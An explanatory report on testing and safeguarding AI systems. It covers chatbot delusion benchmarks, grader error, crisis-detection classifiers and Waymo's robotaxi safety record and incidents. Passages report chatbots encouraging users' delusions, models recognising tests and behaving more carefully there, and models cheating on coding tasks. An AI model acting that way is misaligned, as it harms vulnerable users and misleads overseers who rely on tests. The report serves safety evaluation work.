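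Newer models improved, but by less than a comparison with the original replies suggests. Delusional behaviour appeared in 86.2% of the original replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. However, when the researchers reran GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, on the same histories, it appeared in only 50.3% of replies. They had picked those conversations because they contained bad replies, so new replies were likely to look better even from the same model. The rerun also lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and memory. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the rerun is therefore fairer, and the improvement is still large.

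Progress was uneven elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed more delusional behaviour than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved as if it had a personal relationship with the user in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Short tests and simulated users

A test of single messages can't detect harm that builds up over weeks, since each reply may look acceptable by itself. Even the longer tests are short compared with real cases. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported harm, an average of more than 20,000 each, for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The main DelusionEval test uses at most 20 messages at a time, partly because the researchers had to remove personal details by hand.

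Another weakness of replaying a history is that the new model must continue a conversation that a different model has already mishandled. The new model's own earlier replies might have kept the user out of trouble. A simulated user avoids this problem by responding to what the new model writes, but may not behave like a person, so *Synthetic Users, Real Differences (2026)* urges caution about such users. In *Lost in Delusion (2026)*, two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology checked whether the simulated messages expressed the intended distress and delusions. That is a sensible check on single messages, but it doesn't show that the whole conversation is realistic.

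Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that how researchers access a model matters. Most test through an API, which lets their software send messages to the model directly. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half in the ChatGPT app, where research assistants pasted in each message by hand.

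GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app. But GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. An API test could therefore make a product look either more or less dangerous than it is.

Results also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour when tested through the API. By early October, the same API test gave roughly the reverse.

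### How grading errors change the result

A grader can flag acceptable replies as well as miss real failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the grader catches a share *c* of failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable replies, the measured rate is:

*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The grading method behind DelusionEval agreed with human annotators 77.9% of the time. That sounds fairly good, but accuracy alone says little about the error in a failure rate. Here are two hypothetical graders that are both 78% accurate when half the replies are failures:

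| True failure rate | Grader that catches 78% and wrongly flags 22% | Grader that catches 60% and wrongly flags 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.6% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 24.8% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 32.0% |

If the true failure rate is 5%, the first grader overestimates it fivefold, and only about one in six of the replies it flags is a real failure. If the true rate is 50%, the second grader misses many of the failures. Moore and colleagues set their grader's thresholds to limit false alarms, so it may be closer to the second type.

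A tester who knows both error rates can calculate the true rate by subtracting *f* from the measured rate and dividing by *c* − *f*. This works only if the grader makes the same errors on the new conversations as on the ones used to check it.

The choice of judge model also matters. When Anthropic compared 11 judge models' scores for 40 transcripts with its staff's scores, the correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B.

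Human graders also disagree. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the two human graders' scores had a correlation of only 0.41. Sterna and colleagues' raters at first agreed poorly on whether a model had told the user to stop using the chatbot (0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some had counted any advice to see a professional as telling the user to stop. With a stricter definition, two coders agreed on 95.3% of a sample, so much of the original disagreement came from unclear instructions.

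None of this shows that the graders would agree with experienced clinicians. Kirgis and colleagues used labels from research assistants, and Sterna and colleagues used labels from psychology students. A model that matches those labels could repeat the labelers' mistakes about what helps a person in a crisis.

### Leaked tests and models that recognise them

If a test's questions end up in a model's training data, the model can learn to answer them well without behaving any better elsewhere. Publishing a test, as Au Yeung and colleagues did with all their scripts, lets other researchers check it but makes such leaks more likely. Bloom reduces the problem by generating new scenarios on each run, although a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar ones.

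Models can also recognise that they are in a test and behave more carefully. If a model fails in 10% of ordinary conversations, but recognises 40% of tests and never fails in those, its measured failure rate is 6%.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced more realistic test instructions and a filter that made the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes cut how often Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic had no firm evidence about models that recognise a test without saying so. Most models behaved badly about as often after the changes as before, which is mildly reassuring.

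Much of the later work on realism concerns programming. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easily Petri's coding tests could be mistaken for real use. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%, without significantly changing how often models cheated on the task.

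*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) dates Petri 3.0 to May 2026. This version has an add-on called Dish that runs tests with the model's real system prompt and surrounding software. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* recommends it for coding agents already in use. Dish is less helpful for testing conversations about delusions, where a realistic test needs a convincing person more than convincing files.

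### What system cards cover

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish them, but conversational failures have played a different role in each company's testing.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one of Petri's scores measures encouragement of user delusions. The Sonnet 4.5 card discussed the model's ability to recognise tests, an ability that makes some of its good scores harder to interpret. Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress rather than to block releases, and it promised to change this. Kirgis and colleagues cite one side's allegation in a lawsuit that the later GPT-5 card still revealed inadequate testing for harmful conversations.

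Petri's scores don't measure how many users will encounter a failure. Anthropic says they are useful mainly for comparison, because the absolute numbers depend on which test instructions its staff chose to include.

OpenAI said it publishes system cards for "big new launches". It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and under that policy such an update could reach users without its own card. The notes on known limitations that OpenAI had promised would fill part of this gap.

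Cards that describe a model also leave out much of the product. For example, ChatGPT can move a sensitive conversation to a different model partway through. Kirgis and colleagues found no way for outside researchers to test this automatically on a large scale.

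## Safeguards that act while the system runs

Tests before release never find every failure, so companies also add safeguards, which are components outside the main model that detect danger during use and block an output, stop the system or hand over control. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for relying heavily on safeguards because nobody understands a learned component well enough to be sure that it will almost never fail. They say engineers should trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that they do understand.

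### A simple guard around a learned system

One of their examples is a drone that a neural network flies within a permitted block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a guidance system takes over if it leaves the block. Neither system uses machine learning, so engineers can check both by conventional methods without understanding the network.

This is much harder for a car, because a guard against hitting pedestrians must know where they are, and detecting them reliably usually takes machine learning. A guard that applies the RSS driving rules to the planner's own list of objects cannot account for objects missing from that list.

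One safeguard is an emergency brake that relies on simple sensing without machine learning. Such a brake is crude, and might stop the car for a cardboard box that the main software had correctly decided to drive over. It also covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

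Another answer is to give the guard its own learned perception with a simpler task, such as detecting that something is in the road without working out whether it is a bicycle or a bin. This probably helps, but nobody can show by how much.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend combining the two, an arrangement called defence in depth. The main software drives, a second learned system steps in early and smoothly when it detects danger, and the simple brake acts last. Because the second system deals with most problems, the brake rarely has to act. The strong assurance still comes only from the brake, so it covers only hazards that the brake can detect and stop.

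### When two layers miss the same cases

Suppose a dialogue agent has one filter on users' messages and another on its replies, and each misses 5% of dangerous exchanges. If their errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of dangerous exchanges get past both filters.

Now suppose that 4% of dangerous exchanges use coded language that neither filter recognises. Each filter misses all of those and about 1% of the rest, so each still misses 5% overall. Together they miss about 4.01%, 16 times what they would miss if their errors were independent. Even if the correlation between the two filters' errors is only 0.1, they jointly miss 0.73%, nearly three times the independent figure.

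Independence is very hard to confirm for rare failures. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming a joint failure rate of one in 100 million would take 300 million trials without a joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that tests can support modest confidence in independence and can reveal signs of dependence. Developers should therefore run both layers on the same dangerous cases and count the joint misses. In the example, 10,000 such cases would produce about 401 joint misses, instead of the 25 expected if the layers failed independently.

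### Backup hardware and the safe stop

Hardware faults are easier to guard against than errors of perception. Each computer can send a regular signal to the others, which treat a missing signal as a fault. Software can also compare sensors and flag one that disagrees with the rest. If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still push hard on the brake pedal. An empty car has nobody to do that, so it needs a second way to brake and steer, preferably with its own power supply.

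After a serious fault, a Level 4 car must reach a safe state without human help. Engineers call this state a minimal risk condition, and it usually means pulling off the road and parking. Stopping in the lane is simpler but can be dangerous on a freeway, so the car needs enough working hardware to keep driving until it reaches a safer place to stop.

### Remote assistance

When a robotaxi's software is uncertain about a scene, it can send a question to a human agent in an operations centre. In a February letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that its agents answer questions or suggest a path around an obstacle but don't steer or brake. The car still makes its own driving decisions and can reject the advice. It resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers.

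About 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. A message between a car and an agent centre typically takes 150 milliseconds if the centre is in the US and 250 milliseconds if it is abroad. A full exchange takes seconds, which is too slow to prevent an imminent collision, so the car has to handle that alone. If the connection fails, the car should find a safe place and pull over.

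*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote agents help the cars. Waymo argues in its letter that the raw number of requests isn't informative because the car resolves most of them itself. That is a fair objection to publishing only the raw number, but Waymo could also publish how many requests its agents answer and how often the answers are wrong.

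### The Austin school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so the law required traffic to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. There was no crash. This account comes from a preliminary NTSB report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents for the US government, had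 not yet determined the cause.

The car had stopped correctly, and the safeguard led it to break the law. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey says the event casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The Waymo could have rejected the agent's "No" only if it had been confident in its own reading of the bus's signals, and it had presumably asked because it wasn't. The Senate office also says that the connection may be slow or the agent may lack a US driving licence. Waymo's use of staff abroad doesn't explain this error, since the agent was in Michigan.

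A safer rule would let one agent's "Yes" keep the car waiting but require a second agent to confirm a "No" before the car moved. The car would wait slightly longer at inactive buses, but that delay is acceptable near children. The event came a month after Waymo recalled its software over school buses, and regulators were still examining whether the fix worked in November, according to Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

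### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. The company's product director told city supervisors that the cars had coped well early on. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the requests built up as the outage continued into the evening.

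Such a backlog could arise in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars served by 70 agents, who each need 30 seconds per answer and can together answer 140 requests a minute. If each car drives for five minutes between requests, the fleet settles with about 700 cars driving and 300 waiting, each for about two minutes. If the cars meet dark signals more often and drive for only two minutes between requests, about 720 are waiting at any moment, each for about five minutes.

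Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure may count stoppages rather than cars, since one car can stall several times. People had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

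The company's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

The outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so it could weaken the cars' link to the agents just when the cars needed more help. Because the cars share software, they also tend to fail together. Koopman tells Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, that even a 98% success rate leaves many cars in trouble when there are 1,000 of them. He wants cities to hold full rehearsals, as airports do for plane crashes.

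A stop that is safe for one car can be dangerous when hundreds of cars stop. Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets might have required moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software treats each car separately.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company gave no figure for the extra staff. When the cars ask for fewer confirmations, Waymo relies more on the cars' decisions. The 7,000 crossings are reasonable evidence for that change, although agents had confirmed an unknown number of them.

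### Filters and routing in dialogue agents

Most filters around a dialogue agent are classifiers, models that score text for a particular kind of danger. Some output classifiers check a reply while the main model is still writing it, so they can stop the reply before it is finished.

Developers can also train the main model to refuse dangerous requests, but then the same network has to interpret each request and block the dangerous ones. Bloomfield and Rushby think such internal guardrails may help but can't provide assurance, because a misinterpretation affects both tasks. They prefer a separate model as the guard, though they consider even that only weakly assured.

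The best published results concern weapons. In January 2025, Anthropic reported that input and output classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by about 24%. Four people still got through all eight levels of a public challenge that February, so a low success rate for prepared attacks doesn't mean that a determined person will fail.

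Anthropic described a version that needs less computation in January 2026. A light check covers all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation. This version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A conversation about distress is probably harder to classify than a request for a nerve agent recipe, so these figures don't apply to crisis detection.

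A product can also respond to a warning without blocking the conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI said it would begin routing conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that spends longer reasoning before it answers. This helps only if the router detects the distress and the second model handles it better. In October, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

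### Crisis detection and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when few users are at risk. Suppose a detector catches 95% of users at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the others (its specificity). OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among a million users, the detector would give these results:

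| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 1,425 | 9,985 |
| **No alarm** | 75 | 988,515 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 alarms are correct, or about one in eight. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would set off about 13.7 million alarms a week. If each took a person five minutes to review, the company would need about 28,500 full-time reviewers.

The right response to an alarm therefore depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The mildest response is a crisis referral, such as showing the number of a suicide helpline. An unnecessary referral does the user little harm, so the company can show the number often, but a referral doesn't help someone who ignores it.

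Telling a parent is more intrusive. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and when its system flags possible self-harm on a linked teenager's account, a small trained team reviews the case before the company alerts the parents. If the reviewers recognised 90% of the real cases and dismissed 95% of the false alarms, 72% of the remaining alarms in the example above would be correct. But the share of at-risk users this safeguard misses would rise from 5% to 14.5%, because both the detector and the reviewers must recognise a case.

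Human reviewers also make predictable errors. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. A reviewer who sees seven false alarms for every real one could easily start dismissing alarms too quickly.

Parental alerts cover only teenagers who have linked their accounts, but age estimation can extend other protections to those who haven't. OpenAI began introducing it in ChatGPT in January 2026, using clues such as the hours when someone is active and how long the account has existed. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the stricter settings for minors. This protects more teenagers, but some adults have to prove their age with a selfie or an identity document to lift those settings.

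### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training can weaken as a conversation grows. In its example, a model correctly suggests a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. In October, OpenAI claimed that its updated model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

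Anthropic's December 2025 results also suggest that long conversations are harder. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky single messages about suicide and self-harm, but did so in only 86% of longer test conversations. The two tests used different material, so length may not explain the whole gap.

A separate classifier that reads only the last few messages should be less affected by the length of the conversation, but it can miss a danger that builds up slowly. Giving it the whole history solves that problem but takes more compute, and the classifier may itself become less reliable with long texts.

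### Setting an alarm threshold with a guarantee

A detector usually gives each conversation a score, and the company decides how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal risk control can set this threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a chosen limit. Some researchers also use the method to decide when a model should decline to answer.

The method needs *n* labelled examples and a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. For a crisis detector, the examples are conversations with users at risk, and the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. If *R* is the average loss on the examples and *α* is the limit, the company chooses the least cautious threshold that satisfies:

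(*nR* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With 999 examples and a limit of 5%, the detector may miss at most 49 of them, so the company sets the threshold at the 50th-lowest score. If the next at-risk conversation comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000 scores. The detector misses it only if it ranks among the lowest 50, a 5% chance. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for this new conversation. With fewer than 19 examples, the detector can meet the 5% limit only by flagging everything.

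The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples and new conversations, so any one threshold may do worse. The detector can also miss far more than 5% of one group if it does better on the others, and the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms.

Changes in use can break the guarantee. Suppose the company set its threshold using English conversations, and the detector misses 5% of at-risk conversations in English but 40% in another language. If that language grows to 20% of at-risk conversations, the overall miss rate rises to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12%. New slang, a software update or users who learn which words trigger an alarm could also raise the miss rate.

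If the company knows how use has changed, it can give more weight to examples that resemble current conversations, or collect new ones and set the threshold again. But it may not notice the change, because the conversations the detector misses don't raise an alarm.

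## The safety record of driverless cars in service

Once a driverless fleet is in service, anyone with its mileage and crash reports can calculate its crash rate rather than rely on predictions from tests. Waymo's crash rate is far below that of human drivers, but its cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses and driven into construction zones, even after the company issued fixes.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

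Waymo counts its crashes using the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. It includes every crash that caused an injury or set off an airbag if its car was in traffic and made contact, regardless of who was at fault. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car.

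Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and then makes two corrections.

Waymo raises its benchmark for all injury crashes to account for those not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which increases the benchmark by 47%. Waymo does not make this correction to its benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

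The other correction is for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark weights the human crash rates in the same proportion, which gives 4.8. A fleet with 2.4 crashes per million miles is 50% below this weighted benchmark, but only 14% below the plain average. Weighting by area is reasonable, since busy districts are more dangerous, but it can change the result a great deal.

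Waymo reports the rates below for 271.3 million rider-only miles to June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from its published percentages, and the 95% intervals are calculated from those counts using Waymo's statistical method, an exact Poisson interval.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
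| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Even the top of the interval for serious crashes is about 85% below the benchmark, so chance can't explain the difference. Neither can the correction for unreported injuries. Without it, the injury benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

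The advantage depends on the type of crash. In collisions between vehicles at junctions, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. Front-to-rear collisions accounted for 88 injury crashes, almost half of Waymo's total, compared with a predicted 169. Many of these were presumably human drivers running into the back of a Waymo, which its software can do little to prevent.

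### An independent study and insurance claims

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own analysis of the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, which it describes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers first removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. For example, they always treated a deployed airbag as sufficient reason to report, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

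Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this test. Of those that did, 64 involved Waymo's cars in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had more such crashes in the same places, and Waymo's total was 68% lower. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be between about 59% and 75%. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The two analyses agree less well on individual cities:

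| City | All police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | Injury crashes (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

IIHS had few miles for Austin, so its figure there means little. The two columns cover different crashes and years, but Waymo's human benchmark may also contribute to the difference between the columns for San Francisco. The benchmark injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. Part of the difference between the cities could come from San Francisco's busiest streets, which the benchmark weights most heavily if Waymo's cars spend most of their time there. Waymo's San Francisco rate would still be 73% below the Los Angeles benchmark.

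The IIHS study classified crashes independently but relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish their driverless miles, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey accepted that Waymo's cars were safer "on a limited scale" but said that the federal data weren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence, because a claim against a driver's insurer usually depends on the driver being at fault. In a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) compared claims over 3.8 million Waymo miles with those against human drivers. They found 76% fewer property damage claims for Waymo and no injury claims. Waymo reports that a later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The claims research supports Waymo's crash comparisons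 but is not fully independent of them, because three of the six people who wrote the 2024 study also co-wrote those comparisons.

### Objections to the comparison

Raw crash counts are poor evidence that driverless cars are unsafe, because they tend to rise with the size of the fleet. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California recorded in 2026, up to 19 November. Waymo also has by far the largest fleet there. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling.

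A fairer objection is that Waymo chose the benchmark, though it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash list, mileage and weights and redo the calculation. The benchmark also changes between releases. The San Francisco injury rate for human drivers fell from 7.25 per million miles in the March 2026 release to 6.71 in the June release, perhaps because Waymo's cars had spread into quieter parts of the Bay Area. Waymo's own rate there fell too, so it remained 90% below the benchmark.

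Koopman's complaint that the average human driver includes drunk drivers and people in old cars is harder to answer. The later insurance study addressed the problem of old cars by comparing Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and still found 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Nobody has a good estimate of how many miles sober drivers cover, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. Waymo argues that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring how its cars affect safety on today's roads. That is true, but a city could reasonably want a robotaxi to be safer than a careful taxi driver, and no public data exist for that comparison.

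A robotaxi also has no driver to injure and often travels empty, which lowers its injury count without making it drive any better. But airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is the same 82%. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. If a Waymo stops suddenly and two other cars hit each other without touching it, the crash doesn't count against Waymo. Police data treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is even, but it leaves out these crashes for both.

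The evidence is weakest for deaths, because showing an effect on them takes far more miles. Serious crashes include fatal ones, so two of Waymo's three are presumably the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. Waymo marks a serious crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, so the count of three could rise. The company offers indirect evidence from simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they don't test for new kinds of fatal error.

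### School buses

Drivers who stop for a school bus must wait until it has finished loading or unloading, but in 2025 Waymo's cars began driving past the bus too early.

In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the feature then sometimes treated a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and made it drive on. The feature had not done this before the prediction update.

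The fault and its repair then went as follows:

- **22 September 2025:** Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case.
- **October:** NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. At about two million miles a week, NHTSA considered earlier cases very likely. Waymo's engineers found the cause in the same month.
- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installed a fix in all the affected cars.
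- **10 December:** Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. A recall is the formal remedy for a safety defect, and in this case every car already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.
- **12 January 2026:** A car passed a bus in Austin after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. The Austin school district had by now counted 24 violations, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.
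- **25 March:** Another car passed an Austin bus while children were boarding, as Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports.
- **6 November:** NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked.

The Austin district had lost patience with Waymo long before the query. According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, it told Waymo that five violations had occurred after the company's letter of 5 November 2025, which had offered reassurance about its updates. In another case, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, saying that its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall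 to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars in the five violations may not yet have had the new software, since installation took until 17 November, but that can't explain the January and March cases.

NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified came after the fix. The fix may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the repair and the period afterwards was much longer. If the cars had 20 violations in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. The later cases do show that the repair was incomplete. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). This is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation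 and the police to act on it.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. In the January case, five of them passed the same bus. A 2025 survey cited by School Bus Fleet put illegal passes at about 39.3 million a year, or roughly 12 per million miles driven in the US. Dividing Waymo's 24 cases in Austin by the 15.8 million miles it had driven there by March 2026 gives about 1.5 per million. Waymo's rate during the months with the fault was probably several times higher, and the human figure is a survey estimate, while Waymo's is a count of documented cases. Still, Waymo's cars quite possibly passed fewer buses per mile than people do.

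### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. Problems began in April 2026. Most of the early history comes from Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) covers the events of November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
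|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six separate events in Phoenix, cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of known closures. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. |
| 8 June | Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. |
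| 16 June | Waymo began to install new software. |
| 25 June | Waymo began to return to freeways. Passengers could use them again in July. |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else. |
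| 19 November | Waymo filed another recall for driving in closed freeway lanes. |

Waymo said the spring incidents happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard. The June remedy dealt with both problems. It also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, let remote agents do more to help a car that had entered one, and gave the company better information about planned closures.

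This serious repair still failed within months. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the November filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Potter's (2026) *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Eleven incidents in six weeks are hard to call isolated, particularly when Waymo had already recalled its cars for the same behaviour.

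The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers are present in these zones. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything. The ban affected rides in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the wider suspension also covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy on 20 November.

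Service on other roads continued to grow. In December 2026, Waymo opened its cars to teenagers aged 13 and over in six more cities, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

### Floods, hand signals and a child in Santa Monica

Even after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road, a Waymo might slow down but not stop, according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By 20 April 2026, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy. In May it still had to pause service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

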